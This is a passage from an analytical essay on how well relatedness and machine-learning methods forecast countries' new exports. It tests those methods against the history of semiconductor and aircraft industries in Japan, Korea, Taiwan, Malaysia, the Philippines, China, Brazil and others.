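| Boosted trees | 6,925 | 203 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 97.8% | 0.676 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 8,292 | 213 | 2.6% | 8.3% | 97.5% | 0.697 | 0.53 |
| Past RCA | 11,676 | 263 | 2.3% | 10.3% | 96.7% | 0.592 | 0.39 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 99.4% | 0.5 | none |

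Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly meaningless here. The boosted trees were right 97.8 percent of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 99.4 percent of the time. The trees score lower because, across 412,000 answers, they raised 6,722 false alarms and caught only 203 activations.

Precision and recall are more useful. The boosted trees flagged 6,925 candidates and caught 203 of the 2,561 activations, almost five times the roughly 43 expected from flagging the same number at random. They missed the other 2,358. Ranking by past RCA caught more activations, but only by flagging many more candidates.

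A government is more likely to want a short list for its own country. The boosted trees' ten highest-ranked candidates for a country included an average of 0.58 correct predictions, a precision of 5.8 percent. Ranking by past RCA gave 0.39, and ten random picks would give about 0.06. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from knowing which products a country already exports in small amounts. The trees also use the rest of the country's exports, which raises the past-RCA figure by about half.

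AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen activation above a randomly chosen candidate that didn't activate. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The boosted trees scored 0.676 and past RCA scored 0.592. The random forest had a slightly higher AUC than the boosted trees but did worse on the top ten. This can happen because AUC measures how well a method sorts the whole list, including the many candidates that nobody would consider. AUC also depends on how researchers set up the test. When Albora and colleagues switched to broader product categories and candidates with an RCA below 0.1, their random forest scored 0.737. Comparing AUCs from different papers therefore doesn't reliably show which method is better.

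The reported example of a success is Bhutan, which exported no electrical transformers until 2016, when its exports began to rise sharply. In 2012, the boosted trees had given transformers a score well above Bhutan's average. That forecast is impressive for a small country with no record in the product, but hundreds of other products that Bhutan never exported could also have scored well above average. The trees also learn some accidental associations. In a tree for electronic valves and tubes, the most informative product was chromium, which manufacturers use in cathode-ray tubes, but another branch depended on goat hides.

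The forecasts were better at identifying what a country would eventually export than at predicting when, which limits their use to a forecaster who needs a date. In a separate test, Albora and colleagues trained models on data up to 2008 and compared the forecasts with exports in each of the next ten years. Precision on activations rose over time, as countries activated more of the flagged products. But they also activated more of the products that the models had not flagged.

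### Why rare events are hard to flag

The low precision in these tests is partly due to the rarity of activations. If $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that activate, then the chance that a flagged candidate activates follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{activation} \mid \text{flag})}{1 - P(\text{activation} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

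The boosted trees flagged 7.9 percent of activations (the recall) and 1.6 percent of non-activations (the false-alarm rate). A flag therefore multiplied the odds of activation by about 4.8, raising a candidate's probability of activation from 0.6 percent to 2.9 percent.

The same multiplier would raise a country's probability by much more if the event were more common. Suppose three new countries reach the AI frontier in a decade. A flag of this quality would raise a country's probability from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent if all 190 states are candidates, or from 10 percent to about 35 percent if only the 30 best-equipped are. The multiplier would probably be smaller within the group of 30, because the countries that are easiest to rule out have already been excluded.

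The absence of a flag is even less informative. Candidates that the boosted trees didn't flag had a 0.58 percent chance of activating, compared with 0.62 percent for all candidates. A lower cutoff would reduce the activation rate among unflagged candidates but produce many more false alarms.

### How much of the signal is diversity?

Most applied work still relies on density. Tacchella and colleagues tested it on data from 2007 to 2018, forecasting each group of countries from data on the others. They compared the product space with the same network given random proximities. If proximities help show which products need similar capabilities, the real network should forecast much better than the random one.

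It won only narrowly in a single ranking of all countries and products. Past RCA beat both networks, and its precision among the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates was more than twice that of the product space.

The random network does well because its densities reflect how diversified each country is, and diversified countries add more new products. When proximities are random, a country's density for any product is roughly the share of all products in which it specialises. A country that specialises in 40 percent of products has a density of about 0.4 for every product, and one that specialises in 5 percent has a density of about 0.05. A density made from random numbers can therefore predict that Germany will add more products than Angola, but not which products either country will add.

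When Tacchella and colleagues instead ranked products separately for each country, diversity could no longer improve the forecasts, and the random network fell far behind. The product space contained some information about which products a country would add, but it predicted them no better than past RCA did. Removing the effect of diversity from the scores does not fully solve the problem either, because diversity is itself a good predictor. This adjustment made the forecasts worse in about 45 percent of their comparisons.

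This result weakens some of the older evidence. Hidalgo and colleagues' original test compared different countries' densities for the same product, so diversity alone could have produced much of the pattern they found. *Unpacking Economic Complexity and Relatedness for Industrial Policy* (Abrantes de Sousa, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between a country's diversity and its density for a product, using 2010 data for 119 countries. Ordinary density therefore provides little information about any particular product.

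Either relatedness doesn't matter much, or counting which products countries export together measures it poorly. Tacchella and colleagues argue that the measure is poor, and they have some evidence. They built a network without trade data, using only the similarity of product descriptions in the customs code, and it forecast new exports better than the product space did in the pooled ranking. Boosted trees were 4.5 times as precise as the product space among the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates. These researchers overlap with the group behind *Product Progression* and developed some of the methods that came out ahead, so tests by others are valuable.

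Abrantes de Sousa tested how well density predicts a rise in RCA from 0.5 or less to at least 1 within four years, using 773,974 observations of 866 broader product categories between 1998 and 2020. Ordinary density had an AUC of 0.602 and a precision of 2.0 percent. He then filtered out links in the product space that were too weak to stand out from a product's other links, which removed about 92 percent of all links. With the best filter, the AUC rose to 0.688 and precision to 5.0 percent, while density's correlation with diversity fell to 0.51.

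That is a large gain from a simple change, and it supports the view that noise is a big part of the problem. The improved figures are probably a little too good, because Abrantes de Sousa chose each filter's setting to maximise the AUC on the same data he used to score it. With one setting to choose and so many observations, the bias should be small. Even with the improvement, 95 of every 100 products the measure flagged did not appear within four years.

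### Where industries are and where they grow

Country data may be too sparse. Li and Neffke (2023), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, used a larger dataset, covering employment in 415 industries across 927 American cities in 2011 and 2019. They also addressed a problem for the whole literature, that analysts can calculate density in many ways. An analyst can call two industries related if they often share a city, a firm, a single workplace or a country, and must then decide how to correct the counts for chance and how many neighbours to include. Li and Neffke tried 32,480 combinations of these choices and scored each on held-out data.

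Most combinations helped, but 10 to 20 percent failed to beat densities built from random numbers. A researcher who reports only one combination could easily have picked a bad one, or tried several and kept the best. Different combinations were best at predicting the size of industries and their growth, and each did poorly at the other task.

The methods were far better at predicting where industries are than where they would grow. Li and Neffke measured performance by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The best R² was 0.77 for the size of an industry in a city and 0.076 for its growth over eight years. A model that used only the size of the city and the national size of the industry already reached 0.67 for size, so much of the 0.77 has nothing to do with relatedness. For growth, a model without density reached 0.060. Errors in the employment records account for some of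 the difference between size and growth, since they obscure changes more than levels.

These growth figures cover only industries that a city already had in 2011. A second exercise comes closer to forecasting new industries. Li and Neffke used relatedness to predict how large each industry should be in each city, then identified the combinations of city and industry that were furthest below the prediction. If relatedness revealed unused potential, many of these should have had a growth spurt, defined as a rise in RCA from below 0.25 in 2011 to above 1 in 2019. Growth spurts occurred in 3.36 percent of them, compared with 2.68 percent of all combinations.

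Their explanation is that an industry that fits a city well but is still missing has probably met an obstacle that the data don't show. Sometimes the obstacle is obvious. Deep-sea shipping looked promising for Phoenix, which is in a desert, and gold mining looked promising for Pittsburgh, which has no gold. A missing skill or supplier would look the same in the data but be much harder to spot.

Li and Neffke conclude that relatedness is better at identifying industries that won't take off than those that will. Very few industries that were much larger than predicted had growth spurts. Some of this is true almost by definition, because their definition of a spurt requires an industry to start with an RCA below 0.25, and industries that are already unusually large in a city rarely do.

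Li and Neffke also found that the original method of Hidalgo and colleagues, which measures relatedness across countries, ranked near the middle of the 32,480 combinations, while the same method with relatedness measured across cities ranked in the top tenth. This may not hold for forecasts of countries, because Li and Neffke were forecasting cities and their employment data are less reliable outside the United States. They found, too, that the size of related industries predicted employment and growth better than the number of them did, but the usual table of ones and zeros records only the number.

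### How often do countries make unrelated jumps?

For a forecaster who cares about a few strategic industries, average performance is less important than whether countries ever enter industries far from what they already make. Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018), in *Shooting High or Low*, tried to count such jumps among 93 countries, using trade data from 1965 to 2014. To prevent diversified countries from looking close to everything, they compared the density of each new product with the densities of all the products that the country could have entered:

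$$\tilde{\omega}_{cp} = \frac{\omega_{cp} - \text{mean density of the country's options}}{\text{standard deviation of those densities}}$$

A positive value means that the product was more related to the country's existing exports than the country's average option was. The researchers averaged this value over all the products a country entered within a two-year window. The new products were less related on average than the country's options (a negative average) in only 7.2 percent of windows.

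The 7 percent figure is a share of windows, and the share of individual new products that are unrelated to a country's old ones could be much higher. Each window averages all the products a country entered, which can hide one unrelated entry among a dozen related ones. Across all windows, the mean relative density of new products was 0.77 standard deviations above the average option. As an illustration, if individual entries were normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 1, about 22 percent of them would be less related than the average option.

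Being "more related than average" is also a low bar. Countries have no realistic prospect of soon exporting most of the products they don't already export, so a product can be more related than average and still be an unlikely next export. Pinheiro and colleagues also counted an entry whenever RCA rose from below 1 to at least 1 and stayed there, so a country that started at 0.9 could count as a new entrant. Their result is good evidence that countries tend to move into related products, but weak evidence that they rarely enter unrelated ones.

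Unrelated jumps were most common in countries with a GDP per capita of around $25,000 in 2011 dollars, an intermediate level of development, and in countries with better-educated workforces. The main example is South Korea in the mid-1990s. Most of the products it began to export then were less related to its existing exports, and more sophisticated, than the average product it could have added. Chile's new exports a few years earlier were more related and less sophisticated. The researchers suggest that middle-income countries have a particular reason to make unrelated jumps. The products most related to a poor country's exports are mostly simple, and those most related to a rich country's are mostly sophisticated, so a country in between has to move away from what it already makes to reach more sophisticated products.

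Income, education and complexity explain less than a quarter of the variation in how closely countries' new exports are related to their existing ones. These factors indicate what kind of country might try to enter an unrelated industry, but not which country will do so or which industry it will choose.

Countries that made more unrelated entries also grew faster afterwards, by about 0.5 percentage points a year for each standard deviation. The study counts only new exports that lasted at least four years, so it doesn't measure what countries lost on failed attempts. Cristina Pinheiro (2025) argues in *Relatedness and economic complexity as tools for industrial policy* that catching up with richer countries may require unrelated diversification. If so, advice to stay close to existing strengths could steer governments away from the moves they most need. The concern for forecasters is that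 governments may make unusual efforts in industries they consider strategic, as has happened several times in semiconductors and aircraft.

### What the forecasts can be used for

Defenders of the methods can fairly reply that a forecast doesn't have to be right most of the time to be useful. A ministry can't investigate all 2,400 candidate products. A list of ten that contains 0.58 future exports on average has about nine times as many as ten random picks, and the ministry can investigate those ten using local knowledge missing from trade tables. Checking a bad suggestion may take little work. The harm a false alarm could do in a decision about export controls is a separate question.

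When Albora and colleagues grouped candidates by score, those with higher scores activated more often, although the pattern was noisy at the top, where there were few cases. A high score is therefore a reason to raise a low probability estimate somewhat. Tacchella and colleagues report that the World Bank and the European Commission have started using the newer methods. *Vulnerabilities and capabilities in the EU Automotive industry* (2025) applies them to the products that European carmakers and their suppliers might export next.

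Forecasting which countries will enter an industry requires predicting effort as well as feasibility. Relatedness arguably measures only feasibility, which is how Albora and colleagues describe their scores. Countries can't pursue every opportunity at once, so a predicted product may fail to appear because nobody tried to make it. But if a country never entered an industry, it is almost impossible to check whether it could have.

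Recent evidence from outside trade supports the basic idea. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) studied which programming skills cities acquired between 2019 and 2023 after having little of them in the previous decade. The average chance that a city would acquire a skill was 15.6 percent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in density raised it by about 5 percentage points. This regression was fitted to past changes, so it doesn't show how well density would have forecast them. The average chance is also about 25 times higher than for new exports in *Product Progression*, which makes new skills much easier to predict.

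Li and Neffke propose using relatedness to diagnose an economy instead of forecasting it. If an industry is much smaller than expected from the related industries around it, that is a reason to look for what is holding it back, for instance by asking firms elsewhere why they haven't moved in. If a country makes precision machinery, specialty chemicals and electronics but no advanced chips, knowing which input is missing and whether anyone is about to supply it is more useful than a forecast.

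## Would they have predicted who came to make semiconductors?

Chipmaking is a good historical test because chips are an input to frontier AI and because two of today's leading producers, South Korea and Taiwan, were poor when they started. But no published study seems to calculate relatedness densities for chips in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan before they entered the industry, or to compare such densities with what happened next. Any answer therefore has to be reconstructed from what each country exported at the time. By about 1980, trade data would probably have pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, but also to Malaysia and the Philippines, which still had no leading chipmaker in 2022.

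The answer depends on what counts as making chips. Fabrication, the patterning of silicon wafers, requires very expensive plants and skill that takes years to build. Assembly, which here includes packaging and testing, means cutting finished wafers into chips, sealing them in cases and checking that they work. It takes more labour and much less know-how. The outcome that matters for frontier AI is whether a company based in the country fabricates chips at or near the best technology of the time.

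### Japan and Western Europe

Researchers at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) describes how AT&T patented it but licensed the patents widely, published its production methods and invited other firms to visit. Its managers expected to gain more from other firms' improvements than from a monopoly. A competent electronics company almost anywhere in the industrial world could therefore start making transistors.

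Tilton's *International diffusion of technology* (1971), the classic study of the early spread of semiconductors, covers the United States, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. All five already had substantial electrical industries, so relatedness would have predicted well which countries would make transistors, but less well which would stay among the leaders. West Germany had stronger machinery and chemical industries than Japan around 1960, so density would probably have ranked it at least as high. Companies in both countries were good at making germanium transistors for radios and other consumer goods, but slow to switch to silicon and integrated circuits (chips that combine many components). Langlois and Steinmueller judge that Japan's position in the 1960s was similar to Europe's and perhaps worse.

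Their later records were very different. Between 1978 and 1989, Japanese companies' share of world integrated-circuit sales rose from 20 to 47 percent, while the American share fell from 74 to 45 percent. The European share rose from 6 to 7 percent.

Most of the differences between Japan and Europe do not appear in export data. Until the mid-1970s, Japan largely prevented American chip companies from opening plants there, while supporting the licensing of their technology. In Europe, the same companies built or bought factories and competed with local firms. European governments responded by merging local firms into national champions, which Tilton thought reduced local competition and left companies ill-equipped to compete with the Americans. Japanese chipmakers also belonged to large electronics groups that could keep investing through downturns, when specialised American firms cut back.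 The European champions had that advantage too, but they sold mainly to their own parent companies, while the Japanese firms sought outside customers abroad.

The American record suggests that relatedness can predict which country will make a product without predicting which of its companies will. The firms closest to the transistor were the makers of vacuum tubes, which did the same job in older equipment. Several of these firms were among the ten largest American sellers of transistors in 1955, but by 1975 only RCA was among the ten largest sellers of integrated circuits. Newer or more specialised companies, some founded by people who had left Bell Labs or its offshoots, had replaced the others. The skills stayed in the United States while the leading firms changed, which is a reason to measure relatedness by country.

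### South Korea and Taiwan

*Development patterns of economic complexity and diversification* (Eum, 2020) lists South Korea's largest exports in 1963 as coated iron, plywood, iron ore and raw silk. None of these is close to electronics in the product space, so a density forecast made in those years would not have predicted that South Korea would make semiconductors. A 1968 World Bank report reached a similar conclusion by other means, advising the country to develop labour-intensive industries first because technology-intensive ones were premature.

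By then American companies were opening assembly plants in East Asia, in zones where they could import parts and export finished goods free of tariffs. "Thermionic valves and tubes", a trade heading that at the time also covered transistors, was South Korea's sixth-largest export in 1970. In 1980 "electronic microcircuits" ranked sixth. Since chips were a small part of world trade, South Korea's revealed comparative advantage in them was almost certainly above 1. A model that forecasts activations would have excluded chips from South Korea's candidate products, because by this measure the country had already entered the industry.

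Samsung made the decisive move three years later, in 1983, when it committed to DRAM, the working memory of computers. It had bought a small Korean chip company in 1975, partly to supply its own consumer-electronics business. Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, recounts in *Making a Technological Catch-up* (2005) that the government wanted Korean firms to begin with chips that stored 1K (about a thousand) bits. Samsung skipped three generations and started at 64K, just as the world industry was moving there from 16K. It licensed a design from the American company Micron and hired Korean engineers who had worked for foreign chipmakers. In *Explaining Variations in Semiconductor Catch-up Strategies in China, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan* (2008), Rasiah, Kong and colleagues date Samsung's arrival at the frontier to 1984. That seems early, since Japanese firms were already turning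 to 256K, but Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world by the early 1990s.

This jump was no distance at all in customs categories but a long way in technology, since South Korea received only 26 American patents in 1980, less than 0.1 percent of the total. Eum mapped the country's electronics industry in the product space and marked where it specialised in exports and where in patents. In 1980 it specialised only in exports, and the patent specialisations came later. A forecast based on patents instead of exports would therefore have missed Samsung too.

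Pinheiro and colleagues found that in 1987 the products most related to South Korea's exports as a whole were mostly simple ones, and that by 2010 the pattern had reversed. A revised version of that work, *The time and frequency of unrelated diversification* (Pinheiro, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021), reports that countries enter unrelated products more often as their exports become more complex, up to a fairly high level of complexity. If so, density is least reliable for countries whose exports are becoming more complex, which are the most likely new chipmakers.

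Taiwan's chip industry also began with foreign assembly plants in the late 1960s. The country's other exports were mostly light manufactures such as clothing, shoes and television sets, but it exported a great many kinds. American customs records for 1985 list Taiwanese goods in 6,257 categories, 1,691 of them for garments. In the product space, consumer electronics are close to chips and garments are far from them. By the mid-1970s Taiwan's density for chips was probably moderate and rising.

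Taiwan's government then supplied the chipmaking technology that the assembly plants lacked. *Semiconductor Industry Development in Taiwan and the Philippines* (Depante and Dedase, 2026) describes how the government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to obtain foreign technology and pass it on to local firms. In 1976 ITRI licensed an integrated-circuit process from the Radio Corporation of America and sent staff abroad to learn it. ITRI spun off two chipmakers, UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987.

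TSMC fabricated chips only for other companies to sell, a business in which no country had specialised before. No trade code describes that business, so no method based on trade codes could have predicted it. Before TSMC, a chipmaker had usually needed to design chips and find buyers for them as well as fabricate them, but Taiwan could enter with fabrication alone. Companies can shorten the list of capabilities that entry requires by dividing the work differently. The Lego model from earlier, in which a country needs every capability that a product requires, treats that list as fixed.

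### Malaysia, the Philippines and China

Malaysia had the same kind of start a few years later. National Semiconductor opened an assembly plant in Penang in 1971, and AMD, Intel and Hewlett-Packard followed by 1976. Rubber and tin still dominated Malaysia's exports, so its density for chips was probably lower in 1980 than South Korea's or Taiwan's. Ranking products by its past RCA, which forecasts new exports about as well as density does, would already have put chips near the top. The country then added consumer electronics, office machines and telecommunications equipment, and by the 1990s it must have looked close to chipmaking on either measure.

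Little fabrication followed. Motorola closed its Malaysian plant, which made old types of transistor, in the late 1990s. The government backed two fabrication companies, Silterra and 1st Silicon, and attracted a German one, Infineon, to make power chips. But Rasiah and colleagues found that Malaysian assembly plants imported almost all of their fabricated wafers. AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies, reports in its *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2024* that Malaysia still had relatively few fabrication plants and that they used older technology.

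Predicting that the Philippines would fabricate chips would have been a worse mistake. It started assembling chips at about the same time as Taiwan, and one scholar whom Depante and Dedase cite estimated that it once had more independent assembly subcontractors than any other country. In 1982 the government declared semiconductors a vital industry and considered paying for a fabrication plant. The company that was to build it took out state-guaranteed loans but used them to buy into an assembly firm. Legislation in the 1990s to attract a plant also failed. The Philippines is now the world's ninth-largest chip exporter but has never had a commercial fabrication plant.

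China presents the opposite problem. Its state laboratories produced an integrated circuit in 1965, and Rasiah and colleagues suggest that Chinese chip technology, apart from microprocessors, was close to the world's best before 1980. That is generous, because making a device in a laboratory is much easier than making millions cheaply. But China exported almost none of these chips, so trade data would have shown a country with no chip industry. Its technology then fell behind between 1980 and 1995, while foreign companies moved assembly there. Its exports of chips and other electronic components rose from $128 million in 1990 to $5.4 billion in 2000 and $20.4 billion in 2005, so its trade record improved most after its technology had fallen behind. By 2022 China was fabricating chips in large volumes, mostly with mature technology. Its progress since October 2022 is part of the history of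 export controls.

### How assembly passes for chipmaking

Customs officers record a finished chip at its full value and under the same code, wherever its wafer came from. Suppose a plant in Manila imports $80 worth of fabricated silicon from Taiwan, packages it and exports the result for $100. Trade data will show $100 of chip exports from the Philippines, although the plant added $20 of value and did none of the fabrication.

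Rasiah and colleagues reproduce export figures that show how misleading this can be. Chips and other electronic components made up 3.4 percent of world exports in 2005. Dividing each exporter's own share by 3.4 percent gives its RCA:

| Exporter | Share of its exports | RCA |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 11.6% | 3.4 |
| Hong Kong | 10.5% | 3.1 |
| Japan | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| China | 2.7% | 0.8 |
| European Union | 1.5% | 0.4 |

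Costa Rica comes first because Intel had an assembly and test plant there and the country exported little else on that scale. Hong Kong comes second because it is a port, and 95 percent of its figure was re-exports. On the usual cutoff, both count as specialised chipmakers, but the European Union does not, even though Infineon, Philips and several other companies fabricated chips there. Similarly, AMRO found that the United States exports only a small share of the world's chips despite its strength in most of the supply chain, because American companies have many of their chips made elsewhere.

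More detailed codes would help, but the existing ones are limited. AMRO mapped the chip supply chain using the finest internationally comparable categories, and it warns that they don't separate advanced chips from mature ones, or foreign companies' exports from domestic companies'. They also leave out design. The code for chipmaking machines combines some fabrication equipment with some assembly equipment, so a country's machine imports don't reliably show which kind of plant it is building.

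The error also affects the measures built on these data. Countries that assemble chips tend to assemble telephones, computers and televisions as well, so chips have high proximity to products that need a similar workforce, and a country that assembles telephones looks ready to fabricate processors. The Fitness method is particularly vulnerable because assembly in a few poor countries, like re-exports, can make chips look easy to produce.

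Recording who owns the plants would solve part of the problem. Tilton's four older measures of how long new semiconductor technology took to reach a country also did not account for whether the producers were foreign-owned. One of these measures was the imitation lag, the delay before local producers copied a foreign innovation.

### Hits, misses and false positives

The table below sorts the cases by whether chips were near each country's exports or far from them at the date of an imagined forecast. The "near" and "far" entries are judgements, because nobody has published the densities.

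| Country and date | Main exports and relevant industries | Chips | Outcome by 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960 | Textiles, ships, radios | Near | Became a leading producer in the 1980s | Hit |
| West Germany, 1960 | Machinery, chemicals, electrical goods | Near | Makes chips, never regained the front | Partial hit |
| South Korea, 1963 | Plywood, iron ore, raw silk | Far | Leads in memory | Miss |
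| South Korea, 1980 | Ships, clothing, assembled chips | Near | Leads in memory | Hit, but already counted as an exporter |
| Taiwan, 1976 | Clothing, televisions, assembled chips | Near | Leads in contract fabrication | Hit |
| Malaysia, 1990 | Assembled chips, other electronics | Near | A few plants with older technology | False positive |
| Philippines, 1990 | Assembled chips, clothing | Near | No commercial fabrication | False positive |
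| China, 1980 | Oil, textiles; chips for home use | Far | Large producer of mature chips | Partial miss |

The two rows for South Korea show that the result depends heavily on the forecast's date. A forecast from the early 1960s fails, and one from 1980 succeeds only because the country was already assembling chips, which therefore appeared in its export data. The methods could have given useful warning for perhaps a decade in between.

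Four of the countries had foreign-owned assembly plants by the mid-1970s, and two of them went on to fabricate chips at the frontier. Predicting frontier fabrication from those plants would therefore have had a precision of 50 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the best general tests. The comparison favors the semiconductor forecast, because these four are famous cases chosen with hindsight and the forecast had decades to come true instead of five years. Thailand and Hong Kong also assembled chips in the 1970s but never acquired a leading fabricator. Including them lowers the precision to a third, and the forecaster could not have told which two of the six countries would succeed.

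Detailed trade data go back to 1962, so a proper back-test is possible. It would have to calculate proximities only from years before the forecast, because the later success of South Korea and Taiwan would otherwise help make chips look close to televisions and clothing. It would also have to measure outcomes using records of fabrication plants and their owners rather than exports. Even then, there would be only two or three successes to examine, too few to show that density predicts better than a simple list of electronics exporters.

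### Money, licences and engineers

Taiwan's exports did not set it apart from the Philippines, but its access to money may have. A fabrication plant cost about $200 million in 1983, and few private investors in a poor country would risk that much on an industry with no local record. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had backers who could cover years of losses. Taiwan's government put up 49 percent of TSMC's initial capital, the Dutch company Philips provided 24 percent, and local investors supplied the rest. South Korea's government drew Samsung into chips through its programme for heavy industry, although Samsung went into 64K memory against official advice and, in Keun Lee's account, without official help. Japanese firms could draw on their parent groups.

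State money alone was not enough. European governments subsidised computer and chip companies from the 1960s onwards with little success, and Malaysia's state-backed plants never came near the frontier. Taiwan's state-backed projects also included failures, such as a word processor for Chinese characters and a two-stroke engine, so looking only at TSMC exaggerates how well its officials chose projects.

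Licences are a better explanation of how the newcomers caught up than of which countries did so. AT&T offered the transistor to anyone who wanted a licence, and the Radio Corporation of America had good reason to sell its process to anyone who would pay. Some of the world's best chip companies operated in Malaysia and the Philippines, but they had little reason to teach local firms to fabricate wafers. Samsung and ITRI, by contrast, were buying technology for their own use and had staff whose job was to master it.

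Engineers with foreign experience made that possible. Besides Samsung's recruits, Taiwan had a panel of senior advisers from American companies and universities, several of them of Chinese origin, who reported directly to its political leaders. One adviser, Bob Evans of IBM, helped persuade reluctant officials to fund a new generation of chips in 1983. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. But the Philippines also had returning talent. Cristino Concepcion Jr. came home from graduate school in the United States and in 1968 founded a company that became one of Asia's largest semiconductor firms, but it stayed in assembly. Experience running a fabrication plant may matter much more than a degree, but no one seems to have counted the people with that experience by country, so this explanation remains plausible but untested.

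Research spending is easier to compare. *Exploring Korea's product diversification model* (Aridi and Lee, 2024) contrasts South Korea, where domestic companies led the move into new products, with neighbours that relied on foreign investors. South Korea spent 0.61 percent of GDP on research and development in 1978 and 1.95 percent in 1993, while Malaysia spent only 0.95 percent in 2020. But much of South Korea's increase came after Samsung moved into memory chips, and was partly a result of that move. Research spending would therefore have distinguished South Korea less clearly in 1980 than it does in retrospect.

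### Fields where knowledge ages quickly

Keun Lee offers a different explanation, based more on the industry than the country. In *Economics of technological leapfrogging* (2019), he argues that latecomers do best in fields with a short technology cycle, where knowledge soon becomes obsolete. Researchers can estimate the length of the cycle from the age of the patents that new ones cite. Pharmaceuticals have a long cycle, so a newcomer has to acquire decades of accumulated knowledge. In electronics, the leaders' experience and factories lose value every few years.

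Samsung's entry fits this well. It never had to master 1K, 4K or 16K memory, because those generations were already being replaced. Lee adds that established firms are often slow to adopt a new generation, since it starts out expensive and unreliable and makes their existing plants obsolete, while a newcomer has no old plants to protect. He also suggests that moving early to new technology helps latecomers avoid the leaders' patents, although he reports that the US banned some Samsung chips for infringing Texas Instruments patents.

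Lee criticises the product space for leaving out barriers to entry and competition from established firms. The criticism is fair to the formula, since density would be the same whether the new industry had fifty struggling producers or three entrenched ones. A forecaster could add the length of the technology cycle as a separate variable, which might well improve forecasts of which industries latecomers enter.

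Cycle length would have been less useful for predicting which latecomers would succeed, since it was just as short for the Philippines as for Taiwan. Lee argues that a country must first build the ability to absorb new technology, for instance through company research laboratories, but that ability is hard to measure before it produces results. Short cycles can help latecomers enter, but they also make it easier to fall behind. China's chip technology was near the frontier in the 1970s, by one account, but well behind by 1995 because China did not keep up as the frontier moved. A latecomer that enters the industry must pay for each new generation of technology to stay in it, and the cost of a plant has risen from $200 million in 1983 to more than $20 billion in the early 2020s. Even after adjusting for inflation, Samsung entered for far less than a newcomer would have to spend now.

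These explanations can be combined into a rule that fits four Asian countries but not Europe. Under this rule, the likely entrants are countries that export electronics, have a domestic company or government willing to fund years of losses, and can buy designs and hire experienced engineers abroad. South Korea and Taiwan met these conditions, while Malaysia and the Philippines did not. Philips and Siemens also met every condition, yet Europe's share of the market barely moved. A forecaster in 1980 would also have had little except Japan to base the rule on.

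## Would they have predicted who came to build aircraft and jet engines?

Aircraft are a harder test than chips, because fewer countries have entered the industry and the failures are well known. Density would probably have given the right prediction for Canada and Indonesia, the wrong one for Brazil and Japan, and a roughly right one for China. These five assessments are reconstructed from what each country exported at the time. As with chips, nobody seems to have calculated densities for aircraft from data that predate a country's entry and checked them against the outcome.

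The closest published work is *Analysing the evolution of aerospace ecosystem development* (Luna, Brintrup and Salonitis, 2020), which covers the exports of six countries from 1992 to 2016. France, Britain and the United States specialised in aerospace throughout, while Brazil, Canada and Germany passed an RCA of 1 in about 1998. The paper found that road vehicles were the product whose RCA most often rose and fell with that of aerospace.

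This is weak evidence for forecasting. All six countries succeeded, so the study can't show how many car exporters tried to build aircraft and failed. Each correlation was also calculated from only five annual values, and the researchers counted only those of 0.5 or more. Two unrelated series of five values would have a correlation that high about one time in five. For French road vehicles and aerospace, the correlations in the five successive periods were 0.68, 0.89, −0.10, −0.86 and 0.93.

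Road vehicles and power-generating machinery were the only products in which all of the six countries except Brazil specialised. Brazil was also the only real newcomer. A forecaster who looked for exporters of these products would have picked Japan but missed Brazil.

### Five attempts

The table gives a judgement of how close aircraft were to each country's exports when its government or leading company committed to the industry. For Canada, the date is when the government bought the second of the country's two main aircraft makers.

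| Country and date | Main exports | Aircraft | Outcome | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1969 | Coffee, cotton, iron ore | Far | Embraer became a leading maker of regional jets | Imported |
| Canada, 1976 | Cars, paper, wheat, some aircraft | Near | Regional jets in service from 1992 | Imported for its jets |
| Indonesia, 1976 | Oil, timber, rubber | Far | N-250 flew in 1995 but never entered service | Imported |
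| Japan, 2008 | Cars, machinery, electronics | Near | SpaceJet cancelled in 2023 | Imported |
| China, 2008 | Electronics, machinery, clothing | Fairly near | C919 in service since 2023, nearly all at home | Imported |

If China counts as a success, density gets three of the five right. Tossing a coin for each country would do at least that well half the time.

Brazil had prepared to build aircraft for decades, though its exports did not show it. Luna and colleagues trace the effort to an aeronautics ministry in 1941, a technical centre in 1945 and an engineering school in 1950. Engineers at the centre designed the Bandeirante, a small, simple propeller airliner, and the government founded Embraer in 1969 to build it. Embraer had a guaranteed buyer in the air force, which ordered the first 80, and the engines came from Pratt & Whitney's Canadian subsidiary.

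Brazil's aerospace RCA did not pass 1 until 1999, 30 years after Embraer's founding and five years after its privatisation. Luna and colleagues suggest that privatisation and a currency devaluation may both have helped. By then Embraer had been exporting aircraft for more than two decades, so a forecast from the early 1990s could have used those sales. But predicting that an existing aircraft exporter would grow is easier than predicting that a country exporting coffee would start building aircraft.

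Aircraft manufacturers need funding to cover the long wait before they recover their development costs. *EMBRAER and the trajectory of Brazil's aeronautics industry ecosystem*, from the Policy Center for the New South, cites an estimate that a manufacturer must sell 200 to 250 aircraft to recover them. Brazil's development bank, BNDES, argues in *A indústria aeronáutica no Brasil* that the industry depends heavily on governments everywhere, through purchases, research funding and export finance. BNDES has an interest in that conclusion because it finances Embraer's exports, but the record supports it. Brazil and Canada challenged each other's aircraft subsidies at the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, and each won at least part of its case.

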